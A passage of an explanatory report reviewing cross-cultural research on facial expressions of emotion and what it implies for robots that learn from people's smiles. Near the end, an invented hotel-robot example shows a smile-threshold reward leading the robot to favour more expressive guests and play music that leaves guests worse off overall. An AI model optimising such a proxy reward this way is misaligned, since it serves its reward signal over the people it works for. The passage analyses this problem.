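| Surprise | 65–71% |
| Fear, with no surprised face to choose | 64–87% |
| Fear, with a surprised face to choose | 28–52% |

Agreement on the same fear story therefore ranged from strong to below chance, depending on the other photographs. The lowest rate, 28%, came from 57 adults who could also choose a surprised or sad face. An agreement rate in this kind of experiment depends on the whole set of options, not just one face.

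The children picked the expected face 76–100% of the time, and Penn State's chapter suggests that they did better than the adults. But they had an easier task. If people either know the answer or guess evenly, the share who know it is

k = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

where p is the share who answered correctly and c is the chance of a lucky guess. Given the sadness story, 81% of adults chose correctly when the other faces were angry and afraid, and 85% of children did when the other face was angry. The formula gives 72% for the adults and 70% for the children. The children also never had to tell a fearful face from a surprised one after hearing the fear story, which was the adults' hardest task. (After the surprise story, 18 of 19 children chose the surprised face over the fearful one.)

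*Chapter 3* also gives results from a larger study that Ekman and colleagues published in 1987. Viewers in ten countries or regions, from Estonia to Sumatra, saw only white faces. They chose one of seven emotion words for each face, so guessing would match the expected emotion about 14% of the time. Agreement with the expected emotion was lowest for disgust in Japan, at 60%. In a second task, viewers could rate each face for all seven emotions instead of choosing one, and in every culture they gave the expected emotion the highest rating.

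Many researchers accepted these results as proof that six emotions have universal facial signals. The 2026 review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes how this idea later influenced anthropology, neuroscience and clinical assessment.

### Russell's critique

James Russell, a psychologist at Boston College, questioned the methods behind this work in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994). He objected that most experiments made viewers choose from a short list of emotions, that each viewer judged a whole series of faces, and that researchers had selected posed photographs in advance.

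Asking people to choose from a short list of emotion words can produce agreement that isn't there when they use their own words. In an invented example, 100 people look at a photograph of a scowling man and say what he feels. Thirty say he is angry, 25 say frustrated, 15 say disapproving, and 30 say he is concentrating or has the sun in his eyes. The experimenter then asks them to choose from six words (happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted and surprised). Those who said frustrated or disapproving choose "angry" as the nearest word. The 30 who saw no emotion have to guess, and if their guesses are spread evenly across the six words, five of them also choose "angry". Agreement on anger rises from 30% to 75%, although everyone sees the same thing in the face as before.

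People who judge a series of faces can work by elimination. A viewer who has already used "happy", "sad" and "angry" may call the next unfamiliar face "disgusted" because that word is left over, which increases agreement with the expected labels. Researchers also increase agreement by choosing photographs of clear poses, whereas a person in everyday life may be half turned away or chewing.

The choice of method affected results as early as Charles Darwin's studies. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, describes how Darwin sent 16 questions to Englishmen in eight parts of the world, who replied that they saw the same expressions there as at home. But his questions often contained the answer. One asked whether shame causes a blush. When Darwin showed people photographs and let them choose their own words, their answers varied much more.

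Ekman replied in 1994 that Russell had misrepresented what universality means and left out contrary findings. He also presented new data on forced choice and called the evidence from literate and preliterate cultures overwhelming. In 1993, he had pointed to experiments in which Izard let people from different cultures describe the faces in their own words, and they still agreed about most emotions. Those experiments are direct evidence against the complaint about lists, though the participants came from literate cultures.

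Izard argued that people recognise emotions in faces before they have words for them. *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) explains that, on this view, words only communicate a perception the viewer has already formed. If Izard is right, people who can't produce the expected word may still recognise the emotion, and a short list of words would help them show it. Free description can therefore make agreement look too low, although a list can make it look too high.

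### Minimal universality

Russell, in *Facial expressions of emotion*, reports that both sides of the exchange accepted at least "minimal universality", the idea that people everywhere can infer something about others from their faces. He thought they might be inferring valence and arousal (how activated a person is).

Someone who sees only valence and arousal can still score well above chance when matching faces to a list of six emotion words. A viewer who can only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, and who counts surprise as unpleasant, would label every smile correctly because "happy" is the only pleasant word. For the other five faces, she would guess among five words and be right 20% of the time. Her average would be (100 + 5 × 20) ÷ 6 = 33%, twice what she would get by guessing among all six words.

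If she can also tell activated faces (fear, anger and surprise) from quieter ones (sadness and disgust), she is right a third of the time on the first three and half the time on the other two. Her average rises to 50%, three times the chance rate, so she would appear to recognise emotions even though she couldn't tell fear from anger.

The Fore who answered in Pidgin in 1969 averaged 54%, and the Americans averaged 83%. The Fore did better than the imaginary viewer on anger and worse on disgust. But their average was close to hers, so scoring above chance doesn't prove that they recognised six separate emotions.

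### The advantage of one's own group

In a 2002 meta-analysis of cross-cultural studies, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance rates, and did better when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This suggests that expressions have a shared core with local variations.

Elfenbein and Ambady's meta-analysis couldn't resolve Russell's objection to having people choose from a list of emotions. Gendron and colleagues point out that so many of the original studies used this forced-choice method that Elfenbein and Ambady couldn't compare it with other methods.

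Elfenbein and Ambady's explanation is now called dialect theory. *Vocal communication across cultures*, which applies the theory to voices, describes how groups develop small differences of style over time, much as they develop accents, so outsiders understand them a little less well. These differences are probably limited, because a frown is unlikely ever to mean what a smile means.

Own-group advantage doesn't account for every difference. According to *Older adults have difficulty decoding emotions from the eyes*, Japanese and Chinese viewers give the expected labels less often than Westerners even when researchers use both white and Asian faces. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a 2026 review, reports that this is often the case for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. But Western researchers chose the expected labels, so a Chinese viewer who scores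 60% may disagree with the answer key rather than fail to read the face.

A difference between national samples may also come from something other than culture. One group may be younger, have more schooling or be more used to psychological tests. To attribute the gap to culture, researchers would have to measure some cultural trait and show that agreement rises or falls with it.

### Sorting faces with the Himba

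In the 2010s, researchers returned to small-scale societies with methods that hinted less at the expected answers. Gendron and colleagues asked 54 Himba, who herd goats and cattle in north-western Namibia, and 67 visitors to a Boston science museum to sort 36 photographs into piles so that everyone pictured in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face.

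Half of each group sorted freely, making as many piles as they liked. The other half first heard the words for the five emotions and a neutral state in their own language, and the researchers repeated these words during the sorting.

The Americans who sorted freely made distinct groups of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed up the sad and disgusted ones. Those who heard the words separated all six expressions. The Himba who sorted freely grouped smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but didn't separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. Hearing the words changed the Himba piles slightly, but they still didn't match the six Western categories.

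The two groups also described their piles differently. The American participants used an average of 4.5 of the standard emotion words each, compared with 0.8 for the Himba, who more often named actions such as laughing or looking at something. A Himba viewer might see a photograph of wide eyes as somebody looking.

Gendron and colleagues scored how consistently people grouped faces with the same pose. The Americans averaged 67% and the Himba 50%. The researchers couldn't calculate what random sorting would score, so the 50% is hard to interpret by itself. Across both groups, consistency was 54% without emotion words and 59% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment supports a cultural difference in sorting more strongly than it supports the idea that emotion words cause the Western pattern.

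Sorting is also an unfamiliar task for the Himba. Some participants (fewer than a quarter) first grouped the photographs by person, and the researchers had to explain the task again. Gendron and colleagues reply that the Himba do well on other demanding psychological tests and that they sorted the faces systematically, though not by Western emotion categories.

### Free description by the Hadza

In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues asked 43 Hadza in northern Tanzania and 45 Americans to describe six posed faces in their own words. The Hadza were a natural choice because proponents of universal expressions argue that these expressions evolved when all humans were hunter-gatherers.

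| Face | Expected emotion | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

The Hadza agreed with the Americans that scowls showed anger, but they also used the word for anger to describe about a quarter of the pouts and a fifth of the gasps. Across all six faces, they named the expected emotion 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the Americans.

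Part of the gap may come from vocabulary. The researchers found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, whereas English has hundreds for emotions alone. 42% of the Hadza said the pouting person was crying, and 58% said the smiling person was smiling or laughing. Gendron and colleagues count these answers as descriptions of actions, because someone can cry without being sad. A defender of universality could reply that the Hadza understood the faces and described them in their usual way.

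The researchers then gave Hadza and American participants a task like Ekman and Friesen's, with a story and two faces to choose from. This time the Hadza chose the expected face more often than chance. The researchers had varied the wrong face to test what people were relying on. When the two faces differed in valence (one pleasant, one unpleasant) but matched in arousal, 43 of 48 Hadza beat chance. When the faces matched in both, such as a scowl and a gasp, only 28 of 48 did. Valence therefore seems to explain much of their success, but perhaps not all of it.

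The same paper counts the other experiments in small-scale societies. Only three papers appeared before 2008, all between 1969 and 1971, and all used forced choice. Researchers have published eleven experiments since 2008. Four of them, including three that used forced choice, support universality, and the other seven found substantial variation. In some experiments, the forced-choice method made invented emotions and made-up vocal sounds appear universal.

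Gendron and colleagues also question the 1969 results. In 1975, Sorenson published figures for a group of Sadong that match the 1969 figures in sample size and pattern of errors, but he wrote that the viewers had used their own words. Ekman later said he hadn't used that method. Either two groups gave the same answers by coincidence, or the two men described one experiment in different ways. The 1969 figures would be much stronger evidence for universality if viewers chose their own words than if they chose from a list.

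### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues compared the basic emotion view with the behavioural ecology view. They worked with adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, and some of the researchers spoke the local language. They asked 36 participants to point to the face of someone who felt a particular emotion, and another 36 to point to the face of someone communicating a social intention, such as a threat or an invitation. Participants could choose one of six faces, say that the right face wasn't there, or say that they didn't know.

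| Face | Chose it for the expected emotion | Chose it for the expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness, 100% | Invitation, 67% |
| Pout | Sadness, 53% | Asking for help or protection, 17% |
| Gasp | Fear, 39% | Submission, 11% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust, 22% | Rejection, 56% |
| Scowl | Anger, 6% | Threat, 6% |

When asked for the angry face, 56% of participants pointed to the wide-eyed gasp, and 69% did when asked for the threatening face. The researchers hadn't expected these results. Westerners usually read the gasp as a sign of fear and submission.

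To check this, the researchers asked 58 other Trobriand adolescents and 58 from Madrid which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Guessing would give 25%. In the Trobriand Islands, 78% chose the gasp and 16% the scowl. In Madrid, the scowl was the most common choice, at 47%. The result was almost the same on two islands. Participants heard a story, so the result did not depend on translating the word "threat".

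Crivelli and colleagues cite similar threatening faces in other societies, such as the wide-eyed face with the tongue out in Maori ceremonial dances. In the 1969 figures, between 25% and 31% of the Fore, who also live in Papua New Guinea, called the fearful faces angry, which is weak evidence that they too saw the expression as threatening.

Participants could choose the same photograph for more than one answer, and the gasping face was still the most common choice when the researchers asked for the frightened face. The researchers acknowledge that they tested adolescents, not adults, and used a small set of still photographs of white Westerners. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, which may make them easier to confuse.

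In an article by Suttie (2017), Jessica Tracy, who supports universality, cited the large number of studies in other cultures with results like Ekman's. Disa Sauter, another supporter, worried that Crivelli's results in the Trobriand Islands might not be consistent from one paper to another. Russell, who worked on the Trobriand study, said in Discover's *Are Facial Expressions Universal?* that the theory of universal signals for specific emotions "just doesn't hold up". In a 2017 talk, *Emotion recognition*, he said that most people in two remote societies, in Papua New Guinea and Mozambique, didn't match faces to emotions as the theory predicts.

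### Rebuilding people's mental images

All these experiments began with expressions that Western researchers had chosen. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues avoided this by letting a computer choose facial movements at random. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes how the computer picked some of 42 facial movements, called action units, gave each a random strength and timing, and combined them in a 1.25-second animation of a face. Viewers classified each animation as one of the six standard emotions.

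Most random combinations look odd, but a viewer's answers to many of them show what she expects each emotion to look like. If, for example, she says "happy" to 40% of the animations in which the lip corners rise and to 8% of the others, raised lip corners must be part of her mental image of happiness. Repeating the comparison for every action unit and every emotion gives a model of how she imagines each expression.

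*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* summarises results from 15 European and 15 Chinese viewers. The Europeans associated each of six emotions with its own set of muscle movements. The Chinese viewers' images of the emotions were less consistent and overlapped more. Europeans relied more on the mouth and lower face, while Chinese viewers relied more on the eyes and upper face.

These images show what people expect, which may differ from what they see on a friend's face or how they move their own. Thirty people is also a small sample. The overlap might mean that Chinese viewers don't divide emotions into these six groups, or that they expect to get more of the information from the situation. Eye-tracking studies haven't confirmed the difference between eyes and mouth. In one, young Chinese adults looked more at the lower face, and in another, Malaysian Chinese looked most at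 the eyes.

Jack's group later modelled the facial expressions that Western European and East Asian viewers associate with more than 60 emotions. The 2026 review of such methods treats the results as evidence against the idea that six expressions are universal. It also reports that Westerners associate broad smiles with intelligence and competence, while people in Eastern cultures may associate them with naivety or incompetence. Western and Eastern viewers could therefore agree that someone is smiling happily but form opposite opinions of that person.

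### Comparing meanings across six countries

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, used a much larger sample and far more expressions. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to sit in front of a webcam and imitate faces from 4,659 photographs. Participants also rated what the person in each photograph felt, using 48 words for emotions and mental states. The imitations produced 423,193 new photographs, and another 7,957 people rated those made in their own country.

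When many people imitate the same expression, researchers can separate viewers' responses to the expression from their responses to the person making it. If the only photograph of a particular grin shows an old man in a suit, viewers may be responding to his age or clothes rather than the grin. Once hundreds of people of different ages and appearances copy the grin, it is the main thing their photographs have in common.

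The researchers trained a neural network on the imitations to predict the average ratings in each country. It had a separate output for each of the 48 words in each of the six countries, 288 in all. Its training did not link the Chinese word for anger to the English one, so it could learn that a face means joy in one country and sadness in another. The researchers then looked for patterns of facial movement that reliably went with particular meanings.

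They found 28 such patterns and judged 21 largely universal. Twelve had the same meaning in all six countries, including anger, fear, disgust, joy, pain and boredom. Four had nearly the same meaning. For example, one face meant "contemplation" in some countries and "doubt" in others. The other five also had consistent meanings, but the result for Ethiopia was not statistically significant. One of the remaining seven meant "awkwardness" in three countries, "determination" in Ethiopia and "craving" in Venezuela.

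The average meaning across countries explained 63% of the variation in what the patterns meant in each country. The other 37% includes real differences in meaning, imperfect translations and sampling error, which the study can't separate.

A list of 48 words is much less open to Russell's objection than a list of six, and participants could choose several. But everyone in the study used a computer with a webcam, and three of the six countries used English words. People who watch the same films and use the same emoji might agree because they have learned the same conventions. That would be a serious problem for an evolutionary explanation of expressions, but it matters less to a company selling robots, which needs its customers to agree, whatever the reason.

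Brooks works at Hume AI, which sells tools for measuring expressions and so has a commercial interest in finding that faces mean much the same in many countries. The researchers themselves limit the claim by saying that they set out to learn what facial movements convey to viewers, not which movements prove that someone feels an emotion.

### What each side can still claim

Dacher Keltner, one of the researchers on the six-country study, had defended universality earlier in a reply to a newspaper article by Lisa Feldman Barrett. He and his co-author wrote that in nearly 200 studies, people in different cultures had matched faces to emotion words as expected. To answer the objection about lists, they cited an experiment by Keltner and Jonathan Haidt in which people in rural India and the United States described faces in their own words and largely agreed. They also argued that Darwin and Tomkins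 had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions, so disagreement about other faces doesn't count against that claim.

That last argument is fair when researchers use arbitrary faces, but it is weaker against the studies of the Himba, Hadza and Trobriand Islanders, who saw standard posed expressions and still gave unexpected answers. Supporters of discrete emotions can still claim that people in many literate, connected societies attach similar meanings to a wide range of faces. According to Barrett and colleagues' publisher, an accompanying article by Alan Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argued for more than 20 emotions, expressed through the voice and body as well as the face, and varying with culture and situation. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that everyone recognises six fixed signals, but it gives engineers less to rely on.

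The behavioural ecology view, that faces communicate social intentions, has some support from the Trobriand gasp and from the wrinkled nose, which participants chose more often for rejection than for disgust. But the same participants matched smiles, pouts and gasps to the expected emotions more often than to the expected intentions, and the Hadza hardly ever mentioned a social message when they could answer in their own words. Crivelli and colleagues note that the view doesn't require people to put such messages into words, because a scowl can make someone back away without consciously interpreting it. Experiments that ask people to name or match what they see may therefore be a poor test of the view.

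Agreement across cultures has the broadest support for valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a face looks. Even the Hadza participants who disagreed most with American labels could usually tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one. But the smile was the only pleasant face in most of these experiments, so researchers have mainly shown that people everywhere can tell a smile from other expressions. Most of the experiments did not test whether people can rank several pleasant faces by how pleasant they are.

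For some agents, it may be enough to recognize that an expression is negative. Arakawa and colleagues' robot car treated all negative expressions alike, so an observer's gasp would have led to the same penalty whether it was labeled "afraid" or "angry". Cultural disagreement about labels would matter much more for a robot that responds differently to each emotion, for example by comforting a frightened person and keeping away from an angry one.

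## Whether people in different cultures make the same faces in the same situations

The designer of a household robot that learns from its owners' faces needs to know whether people in different cultures make the same expressions in the same situations, and whether they do so equally often and equally strongly. Recognition experiments don't test this, because they show people faces that researchers have chosen. An owner in Osaka and an owner in Boston might agree that a broad grin means delight, but if one grins at every good cup of coffee and the other hardly ever does, a robot that counts grins will judge the same coffee very differently in the two homes.

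Psychologists have studied how people in different cultures produce facial expressions much less than how they recognize them. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* found only 21 relevant studies from 1972 to 2024. It also points out that recognition experiments depend on production, because someone had to make the faces in the photographs. If Chinese viewers do badly on photographs of Westerners, the two groups may read faces differently or move their faces differently, and a recognition experiment can't separate these explanations.

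### Athletes who have never seen a face

People who have been blind from birth can't have learned their expressions by watching others. Matsumoto and Willingham (2009), in *Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals*, compared blind judo athletes at the 2004 Paralympics with sighted ones at that year's Olympics. They analysed more than 4,800 photographs, including images of athletes from 23 countries, according to *Facial Expressions are Innate, not Learned*, a post by Humintell, the company Matsumoto directs.

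Matsumoto's team found no differences in individual facial movements between athletes who were born blind, went blind later or could see. In San Francisco State University's *Smiles and frowns are innate, not learned* (2009), Matsumoto called the correlation between blind and sighted athletes' expressions "almost perfect". Losing athletes pushed up their lower lips, and many produced social smiles. Matsumoto suggested that humans may have evolved a way of closing the mouth in response to negative emotions, which stops them from yelling or biting.

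The correlation compares groups rather than individuals. If 60% of blind winners and 60% of sighted winners smiled, the groups would match perfectly, even though 40% of each group didn't smile. The study is good evidence that people can produce these expressions without ever seeing them, but it doesn't show how reliably a winner smiles.

It is also unclear whether blind athletes' smiles express joy. *Emotional "expressions" in congenitally blind individuals*, a page of Lisa Feldman Barrett's notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, describes a study that filmed Olympic medallists behind the podium, facing other people, and facing the flag. They smiled only when they knew people were watching. Blind athletes also know when they have an audience, so their smiles could be innate and still be social signals.

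Other research on blind people mostly agrees with the judo study about spontaneous expressions. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Valente, Theurel and Gentaz, 2017) reviews 21 studies. Seventeen provided evidence that blind and sighted people spontaneously produce the same patterns of facial expression, and eight found that blind people have difficulty posing expressions on request. Seeing other people's faces therefore seems to matter more for deliberate expressions than for spontaneous ones.

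Learning from other people may also affect how much people express. In an early study included in the review, Thompson observed 26 blind and 29 sighted children. The two groups' expressions were very similar in the first year of life, but the blind children smiled and laughed less from the age of two or three. Thompson thought that children need to copy other people to stay as facially active. If so, people could inherit the form of a smile but learn how often to smile from those around them.

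### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

*Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a much larger study, which looked at everyday situations rather than an extreme event like a judo final. Cowen, Prasad and their colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published the study in *Nature*. Its method had five steps, and some of the figures given for them come from Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*.

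1. Raters searched public videos for clips likely to show 28 kinds of expression, preferring videos that included their place of origin.
2. Software found a face in each clip and followed it. English speakers in India then chose which emotion labels, such as "awe" or "doubt", applied to it. They had no training, definitions or examples, because the researchers wanted an ordinary person's impressions. They made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long.
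3. A neural network learned to predict these labels from the face. It analysed how the face changed over time, because an expression that looks like anger at one instant may turn out to be awe. The researchers kept the 16 expressions on which the network performed best.
4. They ran this network on three million videos filmed on mobile phones. A second network used each video's title, description and images to identify its context, such as a wedding or weight lifting. It distinguished 653 contexts.
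5. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each expression went with each context. They then compared the regions.

The last step was a second-order correlation, a correlation between sets of correlations. With 16 expressions and 653 contexts, each region has a table of 10,448 correlations. In an invented example, the awe expression correlates 0.20 with fireworks, 0.10 with weddings and 0 with weight lifting in one region. In another region, the correlations are 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The two rows correlate perfectly because their numbers rise and fall in proportion, even though the links are half as strong in the second region.

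The researchers estimated that regions shared 70% of their associations between expressions and contexts. Expressions labelled "amusement" were more common in videos of practical jokes, "awe" in videos of fireworks and "triumph" in videos of sport. All 16 expressions had distinct associations that held around the world. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones; Africa, for example, resembled the Middle East more than it resembled India.

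The 70% measures how similar the pattern is across regions, not how many people make the expected face. Suppose that in every region, 6% of wedding videos and 3% of other videos contain a certain smile. The pattern would be identical around the world, but a wedding guest's face would still usually not show that smile. The correlations also don't reflect differences in overall strength. If everyone in one region smiled half as strongly in every video, the correlations there would be the same, but a robot that counts only smiles above a certain strength would count far fewer of them.

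### Who chose the labels

In a commentary on the study, Barrett welcomed its use of natural video, but told Scientific American that the raters all came from the same culture and region. They also had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". The network therefore detects what English speakers in India would call triumph. The videos also show only what people decided to film and make public, and many of the people in them may have been performing for the camera.

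The second network might have used a smiling face to decide that a video showed a wedding, which would have made the link between smiles and weddings circular. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, using only the words accompanying the videos to identify 1,953 contexts. The regions were still similar, though slightly less so. Cowen attributed the drop to words being a less accurate guide to context. The researchers also checked the expression network on a separate set of faces and found that it performed consistently across demographic groups.

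Cowen largely agreed with the critics about feelings. He said the researchers don't know what somebody feels from facial movements and don't claim to infer it. People at sporting events in two cultures might make the same expression but feel more positive in one culture than in the other.

His group addressed the language problem more directly in a later six-country study, in which people in each country rated expressions for themselves. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge there that earlier networks had learned from ratings in a single culture and captured less than half of the variation in expression even within that culture. But participants in the newer study imitated photographs, so it can't replace the evidence about what people do at real weddings.

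The raters' shared language doesn't by itself explain the worldwide pattern. If the raters had wrongly called a grimace "triumph", the network would have repeated that mistake everywhere, and the study would still have found that people in many regions grimace at sporting events. A more serious problem is that raters from one culture may overlook expressions that only people elsewhere use. The network would then not learn to detect them, and expressions would seem more uniform across cultures than they are. The network could also have learned from something other than facial movement. If it had learned to associate face paint with triumph, for example, it would detect triumph at matches all over the world.

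### Display rules

Ekman and his colleagues explained cultural differences in expression mainly by display rules. The classic test is Wallace Friesen's 1972 experiment, in which 50 Japanese and American students watched stressful films. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, the two groups produced a similar range of expressions. But when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings by smiling, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same.

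The smiles alone do not justify the word "masked". On the behavioural ecology view, a student who smiles at a professor may be sending a polite message without first suppressing a grimace. The experimenter may also have seemed more important or intimidating to the Japanese students, in which case the groups differed in how they saw the situation as well as in their rules about facial expressions.

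Later research on the 2004 judo athletes offers better evidence of masking because it followed expressions over time. Athletes' first reactions to winning or losing were similar across cultures. Within a few seconds, those from individualistic cultures, which emphasise self-expression, showed more emotion, while those from collectivist cultures, which emphasise social harmony, masked their emotions more. A robot might therefore get a signal that is more comparable across cultures from the first moments of a reaction. But it would need to detect exactly when the reaction began, and people in everyday settings react more slowly and less strongly than athletes who have just lost an Olympic match.

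People in collectivist cultures sometimes show more emotion than people in individualistic ones. Athletes from collectivist countries, for example, showed stronger signs of shame after losing. In a study of 81 eight-year-old boys playing a computer game, Chinese boys smiled more intensely in a team than alone, but Dutch boys did not. A robot that corrected for the number of people in the room would therefore need a different correction for each group.

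Some cultural differences appear very early in life. When researchers held babies' arms still or showed them a growling toy gorilla, American babies produced the most smiles with raised cheeks, followed by Japanese and then Chinese babies. Babies can't be following social rules about which expressions to show in front of others, although their parents may already have influenced them. Among three-year-olds, girls adopted from China into the United States showed more disgust at unpleasant pictures and the smell of vinegar than girls in China did, which suggests that the difference comes from upbringing rather than ancestry.

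The largest study in the review recorded 740,984 adults in 12 countries while they watched advertisements. People in individualistic countries furrowed their brows more. A robot that treated frowns as complaints would therefore count more complaints in those countries, even if people there were no less satisfied.

The review concludes that spontaneous expressions are largely universal and that cultures differ more in posed ones. Its table lists cultural differences in 8 of the 14 studies that examined only spontaneous expressions. This is consistent with the conclusion because most of these differences are in how often or how strongly people make an expression, not in which muscles they use. Such differences may matter little for a theory that expressions evolved, but they matter for a robot that rewards itself for every smile above a threshold, because its reward depends entirely on how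 often and how strongly people smile.

An owner who smiles at her robot to encourage it is smiling deliberately, and the way she does so may depend on her culture. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* cites evidence that Canadians typically raise their cheeks when posing a smile, while Gabonese people don't. Software that accepted only Duchenne smiles (those with raised cheeks) as sincere would miss much of the encouragement it received in Gabon.

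### Countries with many groups of migrants

Display rules don't explain why some countries have stricter rules than others. One theory attributes these differences to migration over the past 500 years. Argentina and New Zealand received migrants from many cultural groups, while Finland and South Korea received them from far fewer. According to *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion*, people in mixed societies initially had no common norms or vocabulary for emotions, so they relied more on faces and gestures to cooperate with strangers, and the habit persisted.

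An earlier reanalysis by Wood and colleagues found some support for this, linking a country's mix of ancestries to how easily others recognise its people's expressions. The later work links that mix to how much people smile and laugh, both between countries and within the United States. The comparison within the United States is useful because countries with different migration histories also differ in wealth, religion, climate and many other things that could affect smiling. These are still correlations, so they can't establish that migration caused the difference.

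A country's average expressiveness would be a crude guide to any one household, because a reserved Argentine may smile less than a cheerful Finn. But a company that launched the same robot in both countries could expect it to receive systematically different amounts of reward in each, even if it served both equally well.

### Similar expressions, weaker in Japan

Researchers need to record both faces and feelings to find out whether groups express the same feelings equally strongly. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, did this with 2,185 short videos of scenes such as births, accidents and practical jokes. People watched them in front of a webcam and rated what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions. The researchers collected 45,231 reactions from 1,332 people who answered in English, mostly in North America and Europe, and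 61 who answered in Japanese.

The two language groups largely agreed about which videos caused which feelings. After an adjustment for variation within each group, their ratings correlated at 0.92 for amusement and 0.89 for joy. The correlation was lower for valence, at 0.74, and the groups showed essentially no agreement on arousal, or how activated the videos made them feel.

The researchers then trained statistical models to predict the average feeling caused by each video from the average facial reaction to it. They tested each model in the country where it had trained and in the other one. They also tried normalising the expressions first:

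z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

where x is the strength of an expression, μ is its average in that country and σ is its standard deviation there. A smile then counts as strong if it is strong by local standards.

| Model trained on | Tested on | Correlation with feelings | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 0.70 | – |
| Japan | Japan | 0.80 | – |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |
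| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |

A model trained on Americans did not work in Japan until the researchers adjusted for intensity, after which it worked nearly as well as it did in the United States. Expressions of joy, amusement, disgust and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Adjusting for intensity made almost no difference across the United States, Canada and the European countries. A robot company could perhaps use its American software unchanged in Poland, but would need to adjust it for Japan.

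These correlations estimate how well the models would perform on averages over very many people. With only one person's reaction to each video, the correlation with the average feeling was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Individual differences also outweighed national ones, since about 70% of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain was specific to the individual. A robot may therefore improve more by learning its owner's facial habits than by adjusting for her country, if it can collect enough data from her.

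The gap between countries is less certain than the number of recordings suggests, because only 61 people produced all the Japanese reactions, averaging 274 videos each. The researchers checked that these participants' expressions did not weaken over time. The raters who labelled the faces were in the United States, and the labelling software was trained on data from English speakers in India, so both might have missed subtle Japanese expressions. But the researchers also measured physical movement and found substantially less of it in Japan.

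Cowen and colleagues told everyone to react expressively because people in a pilot study had reported holding back. The experiment therefore measured how people tend to show their reactions while encouraging them to hold back less. People may express much less in everyday life, and the reduction may differ between the two countries. Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the reactions were equally natural in different cultures.

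### One smile threshold for two groups

Differences in smiling could affect an agent that serves several groups. For example, a hotel robot might receive one point whenever a guest's smile exceeds a fixed strength. If its guests from two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar, are all pleased half the time, but those from Belmar smile less broadly, fewer of their smiles earn it a point.

| Invented example | Arden | Belmar |
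|---|---|---|
| Pleased moments with a counted smile | 60% | 30% |
| Other moments with a counted smile | 30% | 10% |
| Points per 100 moments, half of them pleased | 45 | 20 |
| Points per 100 moments, none pleased | 30 | 10 |
| Points per 100 moments, all pleased | 60 | 30 |

The robot gets more than twice as many points from the Arden guests, although both groups are equally pleased. If it can choose whom to serve, it will learn to spend its time with the Arden guests. It would get 30 points from Arden guests even if they were never pleased, the same as from Belmar guests who were always pleased. Yet a counted smile from a Belmar guest is better evidence of pleasure, because it means a 75% chance that the guest is pleased, compared with 67% for one from an Arden guest.

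The threshold also distorts choices that affect everyone. Suppose playing louder music in the lobby would give Arden guests 10 more pleased moments per hundred and Belmar guests 14 fewer. Each extra pleased moment earns the robot 0.3 points for an Arden guest (60% minus 30%) and 0.2 for a Belmar guest. The robot would gain 3 points and lose 2.8, so it would turn up the music even though the guests would lose more pleased moments than they gained.

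Normalising the smile scores within each country would reduce the problem. The robot would subtract each group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation, about 0.50 for Arden and 0.40 for Belmar. An extra pleased moment would then add 0.60 to the robot's reward for an Arden guest and 0.50 for a Belmar guest, and playing the louder music would no longer increase its total reward.

But subtracting the average removes real differences in satisfaction along with cultural differences in smiling. If the robot's service were so bad that Belmar guests were pleased in only a fifth of moments, they would produce 14 counted smiles per hundred moments instead of 20. If the service had always been this bad, the software would treat 14 as normal for Belmar and give the group an average score of zero, the same as a satisfied group. Someone would have to ask the guests how satisfied they were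 in order to discover the mistake.

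## What expression-recognition software measures

The hotel robot in that example correctly counted every smile above its threshold. Real software misreads faces, and does so more often for some groups than for others. Its accuracy scores measure how well it matches labels assigned by strangers, rather than how well it identifies what people felt.

### How a recogniser learns

Developers start by collecting images of faces. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit trained on nine collections, describes several ways to do this. One team searched Google for emotion words combined with the names of occupations, another took frames from films, and a third recorded 123 volunteers as they moved from a neutral face to a posed expression.

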